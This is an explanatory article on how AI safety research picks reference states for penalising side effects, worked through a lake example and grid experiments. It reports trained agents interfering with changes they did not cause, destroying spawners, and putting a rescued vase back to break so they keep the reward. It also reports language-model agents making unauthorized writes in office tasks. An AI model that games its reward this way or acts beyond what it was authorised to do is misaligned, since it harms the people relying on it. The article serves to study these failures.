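# Choosing the reference state for holding unmentioned attributes fixed

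## The instruction to keep everything else the same, and what it leaves open

In AI safety research, a reference state is the state of the world that a designer compares with the actual one to judge whether a machine has changed something it should have left alone. Most papers call it the baseline. Designers need one because a system that optimizes needs an objective, and any objective short enough to write mentions only a few of the things people care about. If the task is to carry a box across a room, the objective covers the box but leaves out the vase standing in the way.

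A broken vase is what the field calls a side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which uses the box and the vase as its example, links the problem to an old one in AI, the frame problem: how to specify all the ways in which an action does *not* change the world. No designer can list them all, but a designer can tell the machine to do the task and keep everything else the same. That instruction is complete where nothing changes unless the machine changes it, but most places change without the machine, as when rivers fall or people rearrange things. Keeping a river's level "the same" might then mean keeping it at the starting level or at the level it would have reached without the machine, and these can be far apart.

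### What happens to the attributes an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the damage in a small mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's true utility $U$ rises strictly with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ also rises with every attribute. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The person can change the world only through a robot, and can give the robot only a proxy objective that refers to $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. Those $J$ are the named attributes, and the rest are the unmentioned attributes.

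Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers name only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feasible state puts all four at 5, for a total of 20. The state that maximizes the two named attributes puts each of them at about 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted true utility as the system optimized a proxy like this one, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The fall occurred whichever attributes the proxy included.

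Whenever an unmentioned attribute is above its floor, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to improve a named attribute, which raises the proxy. The optimization can therefore only settle at a state where every unmentioned attribute is at its floor.

How bad that is depends on how low the unmentioned attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility ends up below any chosen level if two conditions hold. A sufficiently large move in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that much of the result depends on the floor condition. Neth gives an example where value is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing happiness alone ends at about 4.25 units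 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The other condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, which Neth finds implausible. Neth proposes a more modest replacement, that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. This is enough for optimization to end in a loss, and it describes most situations where anyone would worry about a side effect.

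Naming more attributes in the objective does not guarantee that the system will preserve them. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every attribute but give them the wrong relative weights. A restaurant system that optimizes for both meals served and customer satisfaction can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Their theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

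### The repair, and the assumption under it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy makes the blanket instruction precise. Here $s_{\mathcal{J}}$ denotes the named attributes and $s_{\mathcal{K}}$ the unmentioned ones. The robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its value at time 0, so $s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(t)} = s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}$ for all $t$. Its proxy is the true utility with those values filled in, $\tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}}, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)})$. The proof that this works is two lines long.

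1. Every state the robot may visit has the form $s = (s_{\mathcal{J}}, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)})$.
2. Therefore $U(s) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}}, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}) = \tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}})$.

Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, and over-optimization disappears.

The remedy asks a lot. The proxy has to weigh the named attributes exactly as the person would, which is the point at which Cross and colleagues' restaurant goes wrong. The robot also has to hold still a large and partly unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call a difficult problem; Neth adds that nobody can easily hold constant what nobody can measure. (They also analyse an interactive version, in which the person keeps updating the proxy.)

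A quieter assumption sits in the equation of motion. In the model the state at time $t$ is

$$s^{(t)} = s^{(0)} + \int_0^t f(u)\,du,$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the *robot* changes each attribute. Nothing else appears under the integral. If the robot stops, the world stops. For a robot that obeys the rule, an unmentioned attribute's value at the start, its value a moment ago and the value it would have had without any robot are all one number. "Current level" has a single meaning, and nobody has to choose.

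Now suppose the world has its own drift $g$, so that the integrand becomes $f + g$. To keep attribute $k$ at its starting value, the robot must set $f_k = -g_k$, which means acting on an attribute that its task does not concern. If it leaves the attribute alone instead, with $f_k = 0$, the attribute drifts and line 1 of the proof fails, because the proxy still contains the old value while true utility depends on the new one. The instructions "don't touch it" and "keep it where it is" are equivalent in a world without drift, but they conflict here.

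Whether an agent has succeeded can also depend on whether the result is compared with the starting state or with the future without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the no-agent future to grade an agent's performance, though not to tell the agent what to leave alone. Its model includes a separate no-agent transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. In the paper's worked example on a grid, the no-agent future is worth about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state in which people have already put the world, and about 3.7 from improvements that people go on making. An agent that held the world exactly at its starting state would score 4.1, which is no worse than the start but nearly half less than if the agent had never been deployed.

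### A lake that falls by itself

A small example will serve for all the calculations that follow. An agent manages a farm for 30 days, and its objective names only crop output. Next to the farm is a lake, whose level the objective does not mention. The level starts at 100 and, untouched, falls by 2 a day. Each day the agent can draw an amount of water $d$ from the lake for irrigation and can import an amount $r$ into it. With $x_t$ for the level after $t$ days,

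$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2 - d_t + r_t, \qquad x_0 = 100.$$

If the agent neither draws nor imports water, the lake stands at 40 on day 30. An instruction to grow as much as possible and leave the lake as it is does not specify which lake level counts as leaving it as it is.

### Reference, measure and weight

Most proposals for limiting side effects share one structure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it in a form equivalent to

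$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the whole state at step $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, and $b_t$ is the reference state. The deviation measure $d$ (a function, not the amount of water drawn) assigns a number to the gap between the actual state and the reference state. The penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much specified reward the agent will give up to avoid each unit of deviation. For the lake, $b_t$ is the water level the designer measures from, and $d$ could count the gap in either direction or only shortfalls. The weight then sets how much crop the agent will give up to avoid each unit of deviation in the lake's level.

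A designer can pick each of the three separately, and it helps to keep them distinct because changing one does not fix faults in another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated them for this reason in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They traced two kinds of bad behaviour to the choice of reference: interference, which is acting to stop a change that the agent did not cause and that its task does not concern, and offsetting, which is undoing the effects of the agent's own earlier actions to get back to the reference. They traced another fault to the measure, and no choice of reference can fix it. If $d$ measures only how hard it would be to return to the reference state, one irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others.

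Measures of change range from crude to elaborate. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment made of grid cells, applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for every cell that differs from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. With any of these measures, the result also depends on how the state is described. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gives the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. The lake example avoids this problem because its state is a single number, so the absolute difference is enough.

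The deviation can enter the agent's problem as a hard constraint or as a penalty. A hard constraint sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest deviation allowed, and requires $d(s_t, b_t) \le \varepsilon$ at every step, however much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is a hard constraint with a tolerance of zero. A penalty, as in the formula above, allows the agent to deviate but reduces its reward when it does. Krakovna and colleagues argue for penalties using the example of making an omelette. A constraint that the starting state must stay reachable forbids breaking eggs, even when someone wants an omelette. A penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, yet small enough that the omelette is still worth making.

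The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ended the episode and left it unable to pursue anything else. Under their scaling, the penalty for losing that ability was exactly $\lambda$. Finishing was therefore worth $1 - \lambda$, and when $\lambda$ was above 1 the agent never finished. A recent proposal, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the hand-picked weight with one that an algorithm adjusts during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It still compares each action with a designated baseline action, so someone has to decide what counts as a deviation, however well the weight is chosen.

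### Two questions that sort the references

To say what would have happened without the agent's influence, a designer needs a default policy, a rule of behaviour that generates the reference. The usual policy is to take the no-op, the action that stands for doing nothing, at every step. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In the lake, the no-op is $d = r = 0$. $T_\varnothing(s)$ denotes the state that follows $s$ after one no-op, and $T_\varnothing^{t}(s)$ the state after $t$ no-ops.

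The candidates differ in two ways. First, the designer either freezes the reference at some recorded state or rolls it forward in time under the default policy. Second, the designer either keeps the starting point from the beginning of the run or replaces it at every step with the latest actual state (a reset).

| Reference | Frozen or rolled forward | Starting point | Formula for $b_t$ | In the lake |
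|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | frozen | kept from the start | $s_0$ | $100$ |
| Inaction | rolled forward | kept from the start | $T_\varnothing^{t}(s_0)$ | $100 - 2t$ |
| Stepwise inaction | rolled forward | reset every step | $T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$ | $x_{t-1} - 2$ |
| Previous state | frozen | reset every step | $s_{t-1}$ | $x_{t-1}$ |

The inaction reference is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction reference is the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The previous-state reference is the state at the last step, so a comparison with it includes every change since then, whoever caused it.

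Names vary between papers. On the question about resets, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between running the default policy in "initial mode" and in "stepwise mode". In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call the inaction reference "initial inaction" and note that where chance affects the world, a rolled-forward reference is a random quantity rather than a single state. A frozen reference needs only a record of what the agent observed. *SafeLife 1.0* uses one partly because it requires no simulation of the environment.

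Each choice rests on a guess about why the world is in good order. Turner and colleagues describe that guess for three of the four. The initial-state reference suits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The inaction reference assumes that processes under way at the start bring about the good arrangement. The stepwise inaction reference assumes that those processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does, as people living alongside it would.

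A reference state that resets every step can miss delayed effects, which are consequences that appear some steps after the action that caused them. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at first, and by the time the vase falls off the end, the reference state already includes a vase about to fall. To catch these effects, designers use inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. They run one rollout from the actual state and one from the reference state, and compare the two futures.

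The lake example shows how far the four references can differ on the same facts. Suppose the agent draws 1 unit a day for ten days and imports nothing. The level falls by 3 a day, reaching 73 on day 9 and 70 on day 10. The deviation on day 10 is then 30 from the initial-state reference (100), 10 from the inaction reference (80), 1 from the stepwise inaction reference (71) and 3 from the previous-state reference (73).

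## Freezing attributes at their starting values

The initial state, $b_t = s_0$, is the simplest of the four references. It suits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the world has no drift, and some real settings.

### Where a frozen reference works

Krakovna and colleagues reject the starting state as a reference for changing worlds, but grant that it works well where the agent is the only source of change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, presents 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks in simulated office software for agents built on language models. Only the agent's writes change these simulated offices, so the scoring program can replay those writes on a copy of the starting state and attribute every difference to the agent. Attribution is harder in a live mailbox, because messages arrive while the agent works.

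Freezing is also right when people want the starting state to last. A museum wants a painting to look next year as it looks today. Light and damp would damage it if nobody acted, so a climate-control agent that counteracts them does what the museum wants, even if its objective mentions only the electricity bill.

Freezing attributes at their starting values removes the need to estimate what would have happened without the agent. To score an agent, *SafeLife 1.0* ran the environment a second time without the agent, sampled 1,000 states from the end of that run, and compared them with 1,000 states from the end of the agent's run. The penalty used in training was measured from the starting state and needed no second run. Using a record of the starting state also avoids the modelling error that a simulation of the world without the agent can introduce.

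### The argument from what people leave behind

The general reason to protect a starting state is that people have usually arranged it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that because our surroundings already suit us fairly well, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and relatively few ways of doing so would have left the vase intact, so the robot can infer that she probably cares about it. It can't infer whether she cares about the carpets, because they would look the same whether or not she minded stepping on them.

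The algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r(s;\theta) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$, and that she takes better actions more often than worse ones. For each candidate set of weights $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every history $\tau$ that she could have followed over the previous $T$ steps and that ends in the observed state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

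It picks the weights that make the observed state most probable, then has the robot optimize a combination of the inferred reward and the specified one.

Shah and colleagues compared this with a robot that was penalized whenever the features differed from $f(s_0)$. Neither robot broke the vase. The researchers then added a toy train running on a track. The robot with the frozen reference immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The inference algorithm put no weight on the train's location because it did not help explain the starting state, so its robot left the train running. The algorithm did not interfere here, although Krakovna and colleagues expected it to do so in changing environments because it also relies on $s_0$.

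The starting state is evidence about what people care about, but it does not follow that they want every attribute to keep its starting value. To distinguish the attributes they want kept from the rest, the algorithm has to simulate the past. Shah and colleagues gave it the true dynamics of the environment and a hand-written list of features to do this, and needing such inputs removes the practical advantage of freezing attributes at their starting values.

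The algorithm also fails to protect some things that a frozen reference would protect. When the robot knew where Alice had started and no sensible route from there passed a vase, the algorithm learned almost nothing about vases, and the robot broke one on its own route. The robot with the frozen reference went around the vase. Shah and colleagues point out a similar but larger gap, which is that the algorithm would never infer that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, because the oxygen is there in spite of human action.

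### What it requires at the lake

To hold the falling lake at 100, an agent that draws $d_t$ for its crops must import

$$r_t = d_t + 2$$

every day. With no crops to water, $d_t = 0$ and the agent still has to import 2 units a day, or 60 units over the 30 days. If the lake were refilling by 2 a day, the agent would have to drain 60 units over the month, whether or not the farm had any use for the water. Heavy use, on the other hand, is allowed. An agent that draws 50 units in a day and imports 52 has left the lake "unchanged".

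A tolerance only postpones the need to import water. If the level may deviate by 10, the idle agent can wait until day 5, when the lake reaches 90, and must then import 2 units a day for the remaining 25 days. The designer would need a tolerance of 60 to let the lake fall undisturbed for the whole month, but that would also let the agent take 58 units on the first day.

A penalty has a similar problem. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ per day for each unit of deviation. Importing a unit on the first day reduces the total penalty by $30\lambda$ over the 30 days, while drawing a unit on the first day adds $30\lambda$. If a unit of water is worth $v$ when used on the crops and costs $c$ to import, the designer needs $30\lambda > v$ to deter the draw and $30\lambda < c$ to deter the needless import. Both conditions can hold only if $v < c$, meaning that water is worth less when used on the crops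 than it costs to import.

### A formal definition of interference

The idle agent that pumps water into the lake is interfering. Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition in their 2020 paper on future tasks. Let $r_{\text{aux}}$ be the auxiliary reward, the part of the agent's reward that exists to limit side effects, and let $\pi'$ be the default policy. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the auxiliary part remains. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

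$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. With no task to do, the agent should have no reason to depart from the default, so if a departure pays, the auxiliary reward is at fault.

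At the lake, the auxiliary reward under a frozen reference is $-\lambda|x_t - 100|$. Without discounting, doing nothing for 30 days yields a total of $-\lambda(2 + 4 + \dots + 60) = -930\lambda$, while importing 2 units a day yields 0. The incentive to import therefore exists for every positive $\lambda$, but the agent may not act on it, because setting the task reward to zero leaves out the cost of importing.

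Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the definition with a two-state world that starts in $x_0$. Action $a$ lets it move to $x_1$, from which it cannot return, and action $b$ keeps it in $x_0$. The default policy always takes $a$. For example, $x_0$ could be a meal on a table and $x_1$ the same meal eaten.

The auxiliary reward in the example pays the agent for staying able to do a possible future task. With probability $F(0)$ that task is to reach $x_0$, and with probability $F(1)$ it is to reach $x_1$. A task is worth 1 if the agent is already at its goal, $\gamma$ if the goal is one step away, and 0 if the agent can no longer get there. With $\beta$ for the importance of future tasks, the rewards per step are

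$$r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) = \beta(1-\gamma)\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big), \qquad r_{\text{aux}}(x_1) = \beta(1-\gamma)F(1).$$

Both policies collect $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$ at the start. After that, the default policy collects $r_{\text{aux}}(x_1)$ for ever and the policy of staying put collects $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$ for ever. Summing the discounted rewards gives

$$W_{\pi'} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1), \qquad W_{\pi_{\text{int}}} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big).$$

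Staying put is better exactly when $F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1)$, which rearranges to

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has an incentive to block the change if the chance that someone will later want $x_0$ is above about 1%. If the two tasks are equally likely, blocking is worth $0.985\beta$ after the first step and letting the change happen is worth $0.495\beta$. The threshold is higher for a more short-sighted agent, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is still only about 9%.

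A common way to freeze the starting state is to reward the agent for being able to return to it. Krakovna and colleagues show that this reward is the special case in which the only future task is to reach that state, so $F(0) = 1$ and $F(1) = 0$. The condition becomes $1 > 0$, so the incentive exists for any discount factor.

### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues had already tested for interference in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability. Their environment is a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person at the end of the belt eats the sushi. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses none for moving. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps with or without knocking the sushi off the belt.

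They trained simple table-based learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 means that the agent left the sushi alone and 0 means that it removed the dish. They combined each reference with several deviation measures. Relative reachability is the average loss, over all states, in how easily the agent can get to them:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

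where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and shrinks with the number of steps from $x$ to $y$. Attainable utility is the name of Turner and colleagues' measure, which looks at other goals instead of states.

With the initial-state reference, both measures scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding the penalty made behaviour worse. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result, so poor tuning does not explain the scores. Both routes to the goal earn the same task reward in the same time, so even a very small penalty can determine which one the agent takes.

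Plain unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s_0)$, used the same reference state but did not cause interference. The agent could not get back to the starting state on either route, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1. This gave the agent no reason to prefer one route, and it behaved much like an agent with no penalty. The measure avoided interference by luck, and the same insensitivity gave it a score of 0 in another of the team's environments, where the agent could push a box either into a corner or to a recoverable position. When Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt again in 2020, rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start also produced no interference, for the same reason. The broader future-task reward, without a default policy to correct it, led the agent to take the sushi in every episode.

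### Agents that stop other people's changes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist natural change and the actions of other agents. Researchers call an agent clingy when it prevents other people's effects on the world as well as its own. Suppose a neighbour pumps 1 unit a day out of the lake for drinking water. The farm agent must now import 3 units a day instead of 2, another 30 over the month, unless it disables the neighbour's pump. The frozen reference favours disabling the pump if that is easy to do.

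Turner and colleagues found this behaviour in a grid where a pallet moves towards a person while the agent heads for a goal. Six of the seven agents they compared let the pallet through, including one with no safeguard. The seventh, which measured attainable utility from the starting state, went out of its way to block the pallet.

Those agents worked in tiny grids with few possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* tested neural networks on 100 levels of each type, and some levels contained "spawners", cells that keep producing new patterns at random. Agents with the starting-state penalty destroyed spawners to stop the patterns from appearing. They disturbed the random regions more than agents with no penalty did, and they did much worse at their tasks. Large penalties arrived soon after the start of each episode whatever the agent did, and outweighed the reward for the task.

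Later writers have mostly dropped the reference for this reason. Naiff and Goel set it aside in their review, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it can penalize changes the agent did not cause.

### Harmful change and wanted change

People sometimes want an agent to stop a change it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor belt environment, in which a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and rewarded the agent for taking the vase off. Every measure they paired with the initial-state reference did well there, although the penalty only had to avoid making the agent undo the rescue. In both this environment and the sushi one, the belt carries away an object that was there at the start. The starting state doesn't include the information that people want the vase to survive and the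 sushi to reach the customer.

The deviation $d(s_t, s_0)$ depends only on the states $s_t$ and $s_0$. If the lake stands at 80 on day 10, the deviation is 20 whether a dam is leaking or engineers are lowering the water to repair it. Counting only shortfalls would stop the agent from draining a lake that refills, but the agent would still pump water in while the engineers were trying to lower the level.

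The same problem affects changes the agent could usefully make itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice has already used one of two batteries, which suggests she wants the train to run. Under the frozen reference, picking up the second battery counts as a side effect. When the specified reward covered only reaching a door, the robot using that reference let the train stop, while the robot using the inference algorithm delivered the battery.

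Lindner and colleagues argue that the deviation measure must include some notion of value to separate harmful effects from harmless or welcome ones. They describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off more oxygen. Their plant uses an inaction reference, so a different reference would not solve this problem. A reference that follows the world's own changes would keep the agent from fighting the engineers, but would also give the agent no reason to deal with the leak.

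The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* supplies the missing information by listing the writes that the user has authorized for each task. It judges agents against this list rather than by the size of the difference from the starting state, even though the agent causes every difference. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the reply is authorized but a comment on the linked internal ticket is not, though both change the starting state. Agents made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models.

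## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

A frozen reference counts every change as a deviation, even changes the agent didn't cause. The inaction reference, $b_t = T_\varnothing^{t}(s_0)$, avoids this by using the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues generate this state with no-ops, while other researchers imagine that the agent was never switched on.

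### Why spontaneous change cancels out

To find the reference, a designer takes the starting state, runs the default policy forward for as many steps as the agent has been working, and compares the result with the actual state. Whatever would happen regardless of the agent happens in both histories, so it adds nothing to the gap between them. In the lake example, the actual level and the reference level after $t$ days are

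$$x_t = 100 - 2t + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(r_k - d_k), \qquad b_t = 100 - 2t,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$x_t - b_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(r_k - d_k).$$

The reference level now falls by the natural 2 units a day, to 90 on day 5 and 40 on day 30, so an idle agent matches it all month without importing anything. An agent that draws $d_t$ must import $r_t = d_t$, rather than the $d_t + 2$ that the frozen reference required. If a neighbour also pumps out 1 unit a day, the actual and reference levels both fall by 3 a day, so the agent has no reason to touch the neighbour's pump.

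The penalty weight also becomes easier to choose. Under the frozen reference, a weight large enough to deter the agent from drawing water could also make it import water that nobody needed. When the reference is a world in which the agent never acted, a needless import creates a deviation instead of removing one, so a higher weight only makes it less attractive. The designer can deter even a draw on the last day, which is penalized for only one day, by setting $\lambda$ above $v$, the value of a unit of water to the crops.

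The natural fall cancels exactly because the lake loses 2 units a day whatever its level. If it lost 2% of its level a day, a low lake would lose less than a high one, and a 12-unit shortfall on day 5 would shrink to about 7 by day 30 without any action by the agent. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small gaps grow, which makes the comparison much harder to use.

### A proof that interference disappears

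In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proved that this reference removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic world. Their proof applies to a corrected version of the future-task reward, which the agent receives for staying able to do later tasks.

The correction adds an imaginary second agent. After $T$ steps, the real agent is in state $s_T$, and the imaginary one starts from $s'_T$, the state the default policy would have reached by then. Both head for the goal of a possible future task $i$, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent earns the reward only once both are there. If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the default policy, the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that involves the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

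Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps needed to get from $s$ to the goal of task $i$, or infinity if there is no way to get there. While the current task is still running, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}.$$

The proof compares an arbitrary policy $\pi$ with the default policy $\pi'$ when there is no task reward.

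1. The slower of the two agents takes at least as long as the imaginary one, so $\max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s'_T)) \ge N_i(s'_T)$.
2. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, a longer wait is worth less, so $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))} \le \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$.
3. An agent that follows the default policy is itself in $s'_T$, so it earns exactly $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$ on each task.
4. Adding up over all tasks and all steps, with weights that are never negative, gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

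No policy does better than the default, so by the definition in the previous section there is no interference incentive. Step 3 requires a deterministic world, because otherwise two runs of the default policy could end in different states.

The correction reverses the result for the meal on the table. Under the default policy, the meal has been eaten after one step, so the task of reaching the uneaten meal now gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both tasks equally likely, blocking the change is worth $0.490\beta$ after the first step, down from $0.985\beta$, while letting it happen is still worth $0.495\beta$.

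The same reasoning applies to any penalty $\lambda d(s_t, b_t)$ in which $d$ is never negative and equals zero when the two states are identical. An agent that follows the default policy incurs zero penalty, the lowest possible. At the lake, doing nothing for 30 days now yields 0, whereas it yielded $-930\lambda$ with the frozen reference.

The experimental results were consistent with the proof. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the sushi belt with the future-task reward. Agents that computed the reward exactly took the sushi once per episode without the default policy and never with it. Other agents estimated the reward with a small neural network, which the team needed in its largest environment because the exact method ran out of memory there. For these agents, the default policy cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The proof assumes exact values, so errors in the network's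 estimates could account for the remaining interference.

The default policy did not weaken the protection against side effects. In the team's other environments, where nothing moves by itself and the agent can break a vase or push boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from, the results were the same with and without the default policy. The network-based agents caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase environment and 1.04 in the hardest box environment, compared with 1 and 3 for agents with no extra reward. The team's 2019 experiments on the sushi belt support this, since every deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues paired with the inaction reference came close to the best possible score.

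The proof compares policies from the starting state when there is no task, so it doesn't cover an agent that has one. Such an agent has to leave the reference state to complete its task, and may then have a reason to go back.

### What the agent owes, and what it may ignore

Suppose that by day 5 the farm agent has drawn 12 units more than it has imported. The lake stands at 78 instead of 90. If the agent takes no more water and imports none, the lake ends the month at 28 instead of 40, because the whole shortfall carries over from each day to the next. To return to the reference, the agent must import all 12 units, whether it does so on day 6 or on day 29. (Returning to the frozen reference on day 5 would take 22 units, 10 of them to make up for the natural fall.)

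With a penalty in place of a hard constraint, the agent replaces the units it took only if importing them costs less than the penalty for leaving them missing. A unit imported on day 5 removes one unit of deviation from each of the 25 days that follow, which reduces the total penalty by $25\lambda$. If importing a unit costs less than that, the agent imports all 12, since each one reduces the penalty by the same amount. By day 25 the reduction is only $5\lambda$, so an agent near the end of its run has little reason to replace what it took.

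The agent is not penalized for changes it did not cause, including harmful ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a suite of small test environments, describes the inaction reference as intuitive and easy to specify but problematic when the outcome of doing nothing is undesirable. If the lake is falling because a dam leaks, the agent may let it drain. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they use the default policy to represent what happens anyway, and so to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. They do not intend it to be a safe or effective course of action.

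Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted sometimes filters out outcomes that the agent did cause. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Suppose two agents at the lake draw 6 units each, and either would draw 12 if the other drew nothing. The lake loses 12 units whether or not either one acts, so each agent measures a deviation of zero, although together they have taken 12 units.

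### Putting the vase back

Repaying the lake is an example of offsetting that a designer would want, but a designer would not want offsetting on Krakovna and colleagues' second conveyor belt, the one with the vase. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and should then stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode.

In the world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks. An intact vase therefore deviates from the reference, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step after the rescue. The agent keeps its 50 points even if the vase later breaks, so its highest-scoring plan is to rescue the vase, take the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it breaks as it would have done anyway.

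Many of the trained agents did this, but the result depended on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues varied the measures in two ways. First, a discounted measure counts a state as less reachable the more steps the agent needs to get there, while an undiscounted one depends only on whether the agent can get there at all. Second, a measure can count only losses of reachability or value, or count gains as well. The table shows the results for the inaction reference on the vase belt and in two other environments. In one, the agent should push a box somewhere it can still be moved, and in the other, it should not disable an off switch.

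| Measure | Discounted | Counts | Left the vase safe | Kept the box movable | Left the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | yes | losses | no | no | yes |
| Unreachability | no | losses | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | losses | no | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | losses and gains | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | losses | yes | yes | no |
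| Relative reachability | no | losses and gains | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility | yes | losses | sometimes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility | yes | losses and gains | no | yes | yes |

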